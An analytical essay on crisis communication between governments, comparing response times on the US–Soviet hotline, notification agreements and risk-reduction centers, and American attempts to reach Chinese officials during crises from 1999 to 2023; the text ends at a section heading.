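On 5 June 1967 the Politburo met at noon, Moscow time. Kosygin, Gromyko and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, left at 2 p.m. for the building that housed the hotline equipment. Simon and Simon put the message at 3:45 p.m., but they seem to have added eight hours to the Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, which would put the message at 2:47 p.m., less than an hour after the three men left the meeting.

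A few hours is fairly quick for a collective body if it wrote the message from scratch. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had prepared it before the war, because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt when Syria and Jordan were already fighting, and because Kosygin had earlier inspected the machine and said that he might soon need it. Soviet officials did often draft public statements in advance. But Simon and Simon acknowledge that the leaders may simply not have known how far the war had spread. Nearly six hours passed between the first Israeli attacks and the message, and it isn't clear how much of that time the leaders spent deciding what to say.

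There is better evidence of a delay after the decision on 6 June. The Politburo is thought to have settled Kosygin's next message at a session that ended at 3 a.m. in Moscow, but the message did not leave until 12:34 p.m., about nine and a half hours later. Around noon Vasili Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, spoke to an American diplomat as if Kosygin had sent it the night before. Simon and Simon attribute the gap mainly to slow, inflexible government machinery. They also mention that Moscow may have held the message back to avoid giving the Americans a negotiating advantage overnight. Kuznetsov's mistake fits the first explanation better, since a deputy foreign minister would probably have known about a deliberate delay.

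Johnson's long reply reached Moscow at 10:43 a.m. Washington time, or 5:43 p.m. in Moscow. Moscow sent Kosygin's next message at 6:07 p.m. Washington time, 7 hours and 46 minutes after Washington had sent Johnson's. Thompson remembered the interval as more than eight hours, which is correct if counted from when Johnson approved the text.

Most of the bargaining during those hours took place in New York, between Arthur Goldberg and Nikolai Fedorenko, the American and Soviet ambassadors to the United Nations. Goldberg told Fedorenko what was in Johnson's message while Moscow was still preparing new instructions. Simon and Simon, using the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, write that a deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned the mission in New York on an open line to say that instructions were coming. These allowed Fedorenko to accept a simple ceasefire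 if he could not get one combined with a withdrawal. He confirmed Moscow's approval at 5:15 p.m., so the Americans already knew of it when Kosygin's hotline message to Johnson came 52 minutes later.

Moscow was slower than Washington that day, but both were slow on the same subject. Johnson's answer had taken 4 hours and 47 minutes, even though one man was in charge. The Soviet leadership had to change its position, send instructions to New York and deal with Arab objections. Thompson thought Washington would have accepted a ceasefire with withdrawal, which was closer to what Moscow wanted, and he blamed poor communications for the Soviet concession. Faster decisions by the committee in Moscow would not have solved this problem if the Soviet ambassador was still waiting for instructions.

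The Soviets responded much faster in the only exchange that Johnson began. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American naval vessel, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. American carrier aircraft took off towards the scene, and Washington worried that Moscow would misread their purpose. A State Department official telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires at 10:15 a.m., and Washington sent a hotline message about the incident at 11:17. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline, so word from the Soviet embassy had not yet reached him.

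Kosygin replied at 12:20 p.m., 63 minutes after Washington had sent its message and 56 minutes after Moscow received it. His one-sentence text confirmed receipt and reported that the Soviet government had passed the information to President Nasser of Egypt. This was slightly more than an acknowledgement, but it contained no position that a Politburo member might have wanted to dispute. The American warning had needed more clearance than the reply did. Johnson approved it at 11:00 a.m., after the commander of the Sixth Fleet had ordered the aircraft back at 10:40, according to U.S. State Department notes.

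Moscow was faster still on 10 June, although the exact times are uncertain. Kosygin's second message left at 9:44 a.m. Washington time, five minutes after Johnson's first reply was on its way. An American message of average length, 167 words, took about two and a half minutes to print on the original teletype, which leaves almost no time for translation and discussion. Kosygin may have been dictating beside the machine, or his staff may have had most of the text ready. His third message followed Johnson's second by 33 minutes, which is a better indication of how long a substantive Soviet reply took and is close to the fastest American time.

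Soviet leaders had done much of their arguing before these exchanges began. Simon and Simon trace the ultimatum to intense disagreement among them about how to defend Syria, which Israel had invaded on 9 June. Neither side used the hotline that day. Measuring response time from the first message on 10 June leaves out this period, so it makes the collective leadership look quicker to respond to the invasion than it was.

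### Later crises

Simon and Simon's *Forródrót a hidegháborúban* ("The Hot Line in the Cold War") extends the comparison to the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The timings for these crises come mostly from participants' memoirs, which are less reliable than notes typed on the day.

In December 1971 President Richard Nixon used the hotline to press Brezhnev to restrain India. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that the message left late on the morning of 12 December and that a Soviet answer arrived at about 5 a.m. the next day, some 17 hours later. The answer said little more than that Moscow was consulting India. A fuller reply came through the Soviet embassy before dawn on 14 December. Moscow depended on India for facts and assurances, so the wait doesn't show how long the Politburo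 took to agree.

The best-known exchange of October 1973 took place outside the hotline. Brezhnev had used the line on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire with Egypt, but on the evening of 24 October he sent a more serious letter through his ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. He proposed that Soviet and American forces enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise consider acting alone. By Kissinger's account, Dobrynin read the letter to him over the telephone at about 9:35 p.m.

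Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, called Dobrynin back within the hour to say that officials were meeting to consider the letter and to warn against any unilateral step in the meantime. The meeting ran from about 10:40 p.m. until 2 a.m. and included the defense secretary, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nixon did not attend. The Watergate scandal had badly weakened him, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, had advised against waking him.

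Shortly before midnight the group raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. It also prepared a reply in Nixon's name that rejected the joint force and warned against Soviet intervention. Dobrynin received the reply at the Soviet embassy at about 5:40 a.m., eight hours after he had read out Brezhnev's letter and roughly six hours after the alert order went out.

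The group's formal position resembled that of a duty officer with very wide delegated authority, although how much authority Nixon had actually given it is still disputed. The government acted without him, and his absence did not obviously slow it down. Johnson had needed nearly five hours for a less dangerous message in 1967, when he was awake and present. But the response time doesn't show whether Nixon would have chosen the same text or ordered the same alert.

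Victor Israelyan, a Soviet Foreign Ministry official who attended Politburo meetings during the war, later recalled that the leaders in Moscow were surprised by the alert and argued about whether to respond with military measures. Brezhnev favoured ignoring the alert, and the Politburo agreed. His conciliatory answer reached Washington on the afternoon of 25 October, the same day as the American letter. Israelyan's account of the deliberations is unusually detailed, but it is one man's recollection, published more than 20 years later. It suggests that Politburo members could disagree about a dangerous subject and still settle on a reply within hours, and that the party leader's view was particularly influential.

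The Soviet leadership left a clearer record of its approval in 1979. President Jimmy Carter sent Brezhnev a hotline message on 28 December to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and a Politburo decision dated 29 December approved the text of Brezhnev's reply. The Politburo had already committed to the invasion, so its members only had to agree on how to justify it. Still, the decision shows that at least one hotline reply went to the Politburo as a finished text and that the Politburo could approve it within about a day.

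### Gaps in the Soviet record

The evidence shows that a collective leadership could answer within hours. In 1967 Moscow sent a simple factual reply in about an hour, and under the threat of a wider war it sent a substantive one in about half an hour. It took nearly eight hours when it was revising its position at the United Nations. These differences are larger than any consistent gap between Soviet and American response times.

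The comparison is lopsided because Washington has eight reasonably clear replies and Moscow only three, or four if the five-minute message counts. Several of Johnson's messages closed an exchange without requiring an answer, so treating the next Soviet message as a late reply would be misleading. The Soviet replies also came mostly during the working day or evening in Moscow, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the Politburo could have gathered in the middle of the night with its members at home.

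The American notes on the 33-minute reply of 10 June do not record when Moscow received the message, when Soviet translators finished, when Kosygin read the text or who approved his answer, so the interval fits three different arrangements. The full Politburo may have agreed on the words, a few members may have done so, or Kosygin may have written the reply himself within limits his colleagues had already set.

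New archival discoveries might not settle the matter. Soviet officials regularly filed Politburo decisions, but according to Simon and Simon they left out the details of the discussions behind them, and some papers may no longer exist. If a surviving record of the decision gave the date but not the hour, it would identify the decision unit for the message of 10 June but not show how many of the 33 minutes that unit took.

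## Do duty officers and fixed forms speed up warnings between states?

Duty officers and fixed forms speed up warnings when two governments have foreseen an event and agreed in advance how to report it. Missile tests are the standard example. Officials now announce a test by filling in a form whose contents negotiators agreed in 1988. In June 1967, by contrast, President Johnson's hotline replies were delayed mostly while he and his advisers decided what to say. The method works less well when no form covers what has happened, or when the receiving government fails to pass the warning on.

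### What the agreements settled in advance

An agreement can specify what a government must report, who reports it and in what words. The table compares five American–Soviet agreements on these points.

| Agreement | What to report | When | Who sends it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, nuclear accidents | Possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonations; unidentified objects on warning systems; some missile launches | "Immediately"; launches in advance | Governments, over the hotline if urgent |
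| 1972, incidents at sea | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft; incidents between the navies | Planned actions 3 to 5 days ahead | Public warnings for planned actions; naval attachés for incidents |
| 1987, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Whatever other agreements specify | As those agreements specify | Duty officers, in agreed formats |
| 1988, missile launches | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | The Centers |
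| 1989, dangerous military activities | Straying over a border, harmful use of lasers, interference with command networks | On the spot | Commanders, by radio, with listed frequencies and phrases |

The 1971 agreement leaves officials the most to decide during an incident. According to the U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, a state must report an accident or an unidentified object only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so someone has to judge that risk first. The agreement provides no form and names no official to send the message. Urgent messages go over the hotline, and a leader's advisers may want to draft them.

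Sometimes a fairly junior officer has to decide whether to escalate an alert. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early warning system mistakenly detected five missile launches from the United States, and the officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to escalate (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023). Moscow could hardly have sent Washington a message under the 1971 agreement unless his superiors had first taken the alarm seriously.

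The 1972 agreement gave much of the communication to the two navies. Ships signal each other directly when they manoeuvre close together, and the naval attachés in each capital handle complaints. Advance warnings go out by established radio broadcasts, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). These warnings tell sailors and pilots to avoid an area but need not explain why, so they might not learn that the hazard is a missile.

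Complaints could take weeks to resolve. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) describes incidents involving the USS Harlan County, an American landing ship that was observing Soviet naval exercises in the Barents Sea in April 1980. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents had occurred by the 26th. Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington, but the two navies did not discuss the incidents fully until their annual meeting in Moscow, scheduled for 12 May, a month after the first one.

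The head of the US Navy considered postponing even that meeting, and an admiral asked the Pentagon to support him if he wanted a 90-day delay. A legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress for violations, and his argument prevailed. The meetings were too slow to help a captain in trouble, but they could change how the navies behaved. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at the meetings. The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The two navies were still holding the consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

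The 1989 agreement delegates more than the others because it lets the people who receive a warning act on it. Its text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), specifies radio frequencies for aircraft, ships and ground units and supplies phrases for crews who don't share a language. If one side complains that a laser is endangering its personnel, the other must investigate and switch the laser off if it could do harm, and no one has to consult a capital first. The two countries' most senior officers exchange reports about the incident separately, through defence attachés.

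### The path of a launch notice

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. In 1983, a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centers with a broader role, including a 24-hour watch for nuclear incidents and a place to discuss nuclear doctrine. The Soviet negotiators wanted to limit the Centers to nuclear matters, and the two governments settled on a channel for notifications. According to the U.S. State Department's summary of the 1987 agreement, the Centers have no role in managing crises.

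Before the United States tests an intercontinental missile, it must send a notice giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will fall. Officials have few reasons to object to this form because it reveals so little. Under the 1988 text published by the U.S. State Department, a notice for a submarine launch can name just a quarter of an ocean, and the sender chooses how large an impact area to declare. The notice is valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no new message, and neither does a cancellation.

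The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes the next steps. The responsible agency drafts the notice, usually electronically. A watch officer at the Center checks that it uses the right format and complies with the treaty, and other staff review it. The Center then sends it in English within the time set by the agency or the treaty, and the Russians translate it.

When a notice arrives from Moscow, the American watch officer translates it and sends it to other agencies. Every shift must include someone qualified in Russian, and the standard wording allows computers to translate some messages. If a message is urgent, the officer telephones military and intelligence agencies before preparing the written version. The original equipment also gave operators a separate text link, with a printed record, for coordinating transmissions. They could use it to confirm that a message had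 arrived without involving senior officials.

Launch notices still go through clearance, but most of it happened during the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "in essence preauthorized". The agreements set no deadline for translating a notice or passing it to the people who need it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Centers' communication as virtually real-time, but they also suggest measuring how quickly routine messages move between agencies, which would be a better basis for the claim.

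Their figures on volume are more reliable. In 2022 the American Center exchanged about 5,000 notifications with all its partners, or nearly 14 a day. About two-fifths came under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Others concerned conventional forces, chemical weapons and, occasionally, cyber incidents. Staff at the two Centers also contact each other every two hours to test their line, about as often as the American Center handles an actual notification.

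Unscheduled messages are much rarer. The category for service and miscellaneous messages, which would presumably include them, has only 76 entries for 2017 to 2022. The best-known example dates from 11 September 2001, when American forces went on higher alert after the terrorist attacks and the attack on the Pentagon cut the military's own link to Moscow. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the Center to tell the Russians that the alert was not directed at them. The staff could send the message at once, but they had no form for it, and one of the department's most senior officials had to issue it.

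### The link after New START

Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices under the treaty until June. Later that year, American officials told TIME that Russian notifications would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. Day-to-day contact between the two Centers continued, and Russia still sent occasional notices of missile launches.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The launch agreement survived because it is a separate document with no end date, and a government must give 12 months' notice to leave it. In March 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, confirmed that the agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). In May Russia notified the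 United States and other countries of a test of its Sarmat missile. Mail.ru's *Россия уведомила США и другие страны об испытаниях «Сармата»* reports that such notices go automatically through the Russian Center.

Ryabkov added in June that the hotlines still worked and that Russia had no intention of dismantling the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises, according to TASS's *Russia says no intention to dismantle elements of strategic stability with US*. He told RIA Novosti that by October the two governments had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events (*У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026). These recent assurances all come from Russian officials. But the notices seem to have outlasted the political relationship that produced them, which would have been harder if each one had needed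 a new decision.

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had given Washington a brief warning, sent "through nuclear risk reduction channels" according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*. The 1988 agreement covers only longer-range and submarine-launched missiles, and the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia was not obliged to send the warning. According to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, the Russian Center sent it automatically, 30 minutes before the launch.

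No agreement required the notice, so somebody in Moscow must have authorised it, either for this launch or as a standing rule. Thirty minutes is enough if a watch officer telephones the military immediately. A delay in translation wouldn't matter for an ordinary test, which usually gets 24 hours' notice, but it could have made this warning useless.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, happened two years before the Centers opened. The Soviet government announced it nearly 68 hours later, after radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. All times below are Moscow time.

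| Time | Event | Time since explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | Reactor 4 explodes | 0 |
| 27 April, 2 p.m. | Evacuation of the nearby town of Pripyat begins | About 37 h |
| 28 April, about 9 a.m. | Staff at Sweden's Forsmark power plant discover contamination | About 56 h |
| 28 April, 9 p.m. | Soviet television news announces the accident | About 68 h |

Moscow lacked reliable information at first. The plant's managers reported that the reactor was intact, and the head of the government commission did not reach the area until the evening of 26 April. That can't explain the whole delay, though. By the time the government began moving tens of thousands of people out of a town, it knew enough to warn its neighbours, but it made no announcement for another 31 hours.

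On 28 April, Swedish diplomats asked Soviet agencies in Moscow what had happened but learned nothing useful. The Politburo discussed an announcement the same day, and that evening's news carried a statement of only a few sentences. In it, the government disclosed that an accident had damaged a reactor and that it had set up a commission, but omitted when the explosion had happened and how much radiation had escaped. Drafting such a short text can account for only a few of the 68 hours, and most of the delay came before the leadership had agreed to tell anyone abroad.

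No binding agreement with Washington covered the accident. The 1971 agreement dealt with nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines on reporting radioactive releases across borders were voluntary. The agency's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

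If an accident may affect other states, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires the government to notify them "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later notices add details such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Each government must name a point of contact who is available around the clock.

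These rules would have given the Swedes someone to call, and given the Soviet official who answered a list of facts to find. But they require notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours, and the duty applies only to a release that could matter for safety in another country. In 1986 the officials best placed to judge that were reporting that the reactor had survived.

Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, describes monitoring incidents such as Chernobyl as part of the Centers' mission. But the 1987 agreement doesn't require either side to report a reactor accident through the Centers. Either side may send additional messages as a sign of goodwill, so the government that knows about an accident decides whether to report it this way.

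### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. The Norwegians had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in December, but the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, for reasons that remain unknown. The crews of the early warning system saw a large rocket they were not expecting.

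According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. He and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable equipment for authorising a nuclear launch. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to firing anything, but it is clearer that the notice failed. The message had weeks to travel from one Moscow ministry to another, so the speed of the link was not the cause.

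Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through the Russian Center. That seems likely, since the Center belongs to the Defence Ministry and routinely handles launch notices. Using the Center would have avoided the transfer between ministries, which failed. Someone in the Defence Ministry would still have had to tell the warning crews, and the crews would have had to connect a notice from December with what they saw on their screens in January.

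The 1971 agreement also seems to have applied, since it requires each side to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov mention no such message from Moscow to Washington. Officers who have minutes to work out whether they are under attack may not want to spend them writing to the suspected attacker, and a form would not remove this reluctance.

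### Commanders' lines in Syria and Ukraine

Military commanders need to talk when their forces operate in the same place and neither side can give a day's notice of everything it does. Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, about a year after an American-led coalition began attacking the Islamic State group there. On 20 October the Russian and American defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. A telephone line connected the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar with Russian officers at an air base in Syria. Walker and Facini date the line to 2014, which must be too early if it was meant to keep Russian and American aircraft apart.

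A delay can arise even on an open line, as happened near the city of Deir ez-Zor on 17 September 2016. Coalition aircraft attacked forces aligned with the Syrian government, whom the aircrews had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. An American military investigation found that a Russian officer telephoned during the attack but waited to speak to a familiar contact instead of giving the message to whoever answered. The wait lasted 27 minutes, during which the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. The coalition stopped the attack after it received the message.

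The American who answered could have taken the warning, so lack of authority on that side didn't cause the delay. The Russian caller seems to have trusted a particular person more than whoever was on duty. A form requiring either officer to exchange the essential facts first might have saved most of the 27 minutes.

The fighting near Khasham in February 2018 is a harder case, because the battle happened even though the line worked. The American and Russian militaries used the Euphrates as a rough boundary between their areas of operation. On 7 February several hundred pro-government fighters with tanks and artillery gathered east of the river, near a post where American special forces were working with Syrian partners. American officers raised the build-up with the Russians before the attack, and the two sides stayed in contact during and after it.

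The attack began at about 10 p.m. According to Jim Mattis's later testimony to a Senate committee, the Russian command in Syria assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. After that assurance, Mattis, who was the American defense secretary at the time, ordered the attacking force destroyed. American aircraft and artillery fired for more than three hours. American officials estimated that they had killed about 100 attackers, many of whom worked for Wagner, a Russian private military company.

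The line did very well on response speed, since the Americans got a substantive reply while it could still affect their decision. The reply also reduced the danger of a clash between the two countries' regular forces, because the Americans learned from it that they were not about to bomb the Russian army. But it removed a reason for American restraint without stopping the attackers. The Russian officers on the line could not or would not call off the attack, and an instant answer could not make up for that.

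The line over Ukraine opened on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and connected the American military's European headquarters in Germany with the Russian Defence Ministry. By late November an American official could cite only one use, to express concern about Russian military operations near Ukrainian infrastructure. With so little use, the line provides almost no evidence about speed.

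Contact between more senior officials was also rare. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, and Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, did not speak for the 12 weeks between 18 February and 13 May 2022, although the Pentagon had repeatedly sought a call. An open line between headquarters was therefore a poor guide to whether the people in charge would talk.

### How much delay delegated authority removes

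When a message fits a fixed form, delegated authority removes most of the delay caused by deliberation, drafting and clearance. In the approval model, it reduces both the number of readers and the chance that any of them will object. Those who might have objected already gave their views when the two governments negotiated the format, and a watch officer checks a launch notice for errors rather than policy.

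The Centers' record is nevertheless better evidence of reliability than of speed. A launch notice sent 24 hours ahead could wait six hours for translation and still serve its purpose. It also requires no reply, so thousands of successful notifications provide very little evidence of how quickly either government replies. Much of the time that forms save comes from making a reply unnecessary.

Governments could authorize duty officers to do more than send forms. An officer might, for example, confirm that an alarm is under investigation, or that no exercise or launch is scheduled, before anyone senior has reached the office. Such answers would be useful in the first hour of a crisis, but an officer unaware of a secret operation could give a false assurance in good faith. Leaders who fear this will keep the officer's authority narrow, especially for the most important events.

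Authority to speak also helps little if the listener can't act. The 1989 agreement can require a crew to switch off a dangerous laser because the crew controls it and switching it off doesn't change national policy. At Khasham, the Russian officers on the line could speak for their own forces, but stopping the attack depended on whoever commanded the attackers.

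## How has China answered American crisis calls, and who has to approve a reply?

American officials who phoned Beijing during a crisis have usually waited at least 12 hours for an answer, and some never got one. Washington and Beijing have no agreed wording for a mid-air collision or an embassy bombing, unlike the fixed form Washington and Moscow have for missile launch notices. A Chinese official who answers the phone has to ask what the government's position is, and the leadership may not have one yet.

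### The lines between Washington and Beijing

President Bill Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, agreed in October 1997 to set up a direct line between their offices. Clinton told reporters that the line would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", according to the transcript published by the USC US-China Institute. Their foreign ministers completed the agreement in April 1998.

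The military line took longer to set up. The two defence ministries agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008, after years of talks (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). The American defence secretary, Robert Gates, tested it in April with a brief call to his counterpart, Liang Guanglie (Baker, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008). The ministries added video in 2015, and the two governments have separate lines for space and cyber matters.

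The Defense Telephone Link is mainly a procedure for arranging calls. Under a 2015 annex, also published by the USC US-China Institute, the side that wants to talk sends a written proposal with the reason for the call and the name of the official it wants to reach. The requesting side should normally give 48 hours' notice, and the other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours.

Although the annex waives the notice requirement in a crisis, International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) cites these intervals as a reason to expect little from the link in an emergency. Under the waiver, a Chinese defence minister could take an urgent call within minutes. The annex also lets either side offer a substitute when the requested official is unavailable, or delegate the call to someone more junior. The minister could still refuse the call, because the arrangement is voluntary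 and a written "no" counts as a response.

The leaders' line has probably carried at least one real conversation, although Walker and Facini write that it seems never to have been used. International Crisis Group reports that Clinton used it in 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from doing the same. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China*, published a month after the call, supports this account. The article puts the first call at 9:51 a.m. Washington time on Memorial Day, 25 May, and reports that the two men discussed South Asia for 40 minutes. Pakistan carried out its first tests three days later.

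The Arms Control Association dates the line's activation to Clinton's visit to China in June 1998, but that may refer to a formal opening. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998) reported in early May that the line would open soon, which fits a first call later that month. Jiang also used the line in May 2000, when he called Clinton to thank him for getting a trade bill through the House. Wilkison (2000) wrote in *Jiang-Clinton* that the two presidents occasionally spoke on the line.

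### Six crises

The table shows what happened when Americans tried to reach Chinese officials in six crises between 1999 and 2023. The times are approximate because nobody has published logs like those American staff kept on the Moscow hotline in 1967.

| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response | Time to a substantive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Clinton asks to speak to Jiang | No answer at first; Jiang takes a call on 14 May | 5 to 6 days |
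| April 2001: an American EP-3 aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | Embassy staff telephone Chinese officials | Most calls go unanswered until the first meeting | About 12 hours |
| March 2009: Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | Military officials telephone | No answer at first; the two militaries talk the next day | About 24 hours |
| December 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | American crew ask by radio for its return | Chinese crew acknowledge the messages, then ignore them | None by radio |
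| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | The defense secretary and the top general seek calls | Neither reaches his counterpart | Non-response |
| February 2023: an American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defense secretary seeks a call | The Chinese defence minister refuses | Non-response |

After the Belgrade bombing, Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and ask for help with the crowd that had trapped the American ambassador inside the embassy in Beijing. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reported that the United States suggested a call over the weekend without success. Jiang spoke to Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Monday. He took Clinton's call the following Friday night, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference*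 (2000).

Jiang spoke to Yeltsin by phone four days before he spoke to Clinton, so the delay had little to do with the equipment or with Jiang's schedule. A friendly conversation with Yeltsin needed less preparation, and the Chinese leadership may still have been deciding what to demand from Washington. It may also have wanted Clinton to wait.

An American EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan on Sunday, 1 April 2001. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island with its crew. Accounts differ on how long Chinese officials took to respond to American calls. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, write that officials answered no calls for 24 hours. International Crisis Group says 12 hours, and adds that a few officials did answer but had no information. Both cite John Keefe, who worked at the American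 embassy at the time and called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The 12-hour figure seems more reliable, since Crisis Group gives more detail and Freeman and McFarland (2026) also use it in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. The 24-hour figure may come from reading Keefe's "day" literally.

Keefe also noticed that China issued its first public statement at about the time its officials first met the Americans, so the government had apparently settled its position before hearing the American account in person. The timing is some of the best evidence about the order of events in Beijing, because it suggests that officials were waiting for a decision rather than for information from Washington. Neither president used the leaders' line.

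The US and Chinese militaries had the Defense Telephone Link by March 2009. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, remembered that when the Americans called about the surveillance ship, "No one answered. It just rang." Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* reports that the two sides talked about 24 hours later.

In the drone case, the Chinese crew could acknowledge a radio message on the spot, but returning American property presumably required a decision ashore. China gave the drone back five days after taking it. Freeman and McFarland think that neither government used the Defense Telephone Link during the incident, as do Morris and Marcrum.

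In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts around the time of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China then suspended several regular military talks, including the meetings on safety at sea. Clinton had got his call within a week in 1999, but in 2022 the two presidents still had to discuss resuming their governments' dialogues when they met in November.

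Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, writes that Chinese officials at first did not answer American questions about the balloon sent through diplomatic channels, then shared information slowly, evidently because they did not think the balloon was very important. A US Air Force fighter shot it down on the afternoon of Saturday, 4 February, early on Sunday morning in Beijing. Within hours, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The following Thursday, Wei's ministry explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

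Two of the six American attempts received a substantive reply within about a day, and one more did within a week. The other three received none through the channel the Americans had tried. These numbers probably make China look less responsive than it is, because American officials and analysts remember the calls that failed. Calculating a fair response rate would require a list of every urgent request, including those that Chinese officials readily granted.

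Beijing rejected an American proposal for another military communication line in June 2023. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met China's defense minister and announced that the two countries would set up new military channels. Freeman and McFarland expect these channels to have little practical effect.

### Calls that went through

China and the United States regularly use the Defense Telephone Link outside crises. The Pentagon reported two high-level calls in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Americans, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings. When an American raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check and call back once their leaders were ready, and then "Nothing would happen." The staff had no authority to give a substantive reply.

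The link's greatest success came in autumn 2020. Officials in Beijing had misread several American actions and feared an attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea. They thought President Donald Trump might want a military crisis before the November election. According to Freeman and McFarland, participants in unofficial talks between the two countries reported these fears to the Pentagon.

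Milley then used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that no attack was coming. Chad Sbragia, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, called his own contacts and later told International Crisis Group that Chinese officials had described the information as extremely important. Milley spoke to Li again in January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. According to Chen, the call lasted more than an hour, and Milley assured Li that the American government was stable and would not strike China.

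These calls required less of the Chinese side than the ones it refused, because Li could listen to a reassurance without explaining Chinese behaviour or committing the government to anything. The leadership had also had time to consider the danger, since its own fears had prompted the first call. A rule that officials may speak only after their superiors have settled a position would allow such a conversation. The 2020 exchange shows that the channel could carry a useful message, but the time between each American request and the call itself is missing, so the response speed cannot be compared with that of the other calls.

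Clinton and Jiang had a similar success in July 1999, two months after Belgrade. Taiwan's president had just redefined the island's relationship with China. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan Gambit a Seeming Boon to U.S.-China Ties* said Clinton wanted to show Jiang that Washington had nothing to do with it. Jiang repeated that China would use force if Taiwan declared independence. This was already Chinese policy, so he could say it without waiting for a new decision.

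### From the first report to an approved answer

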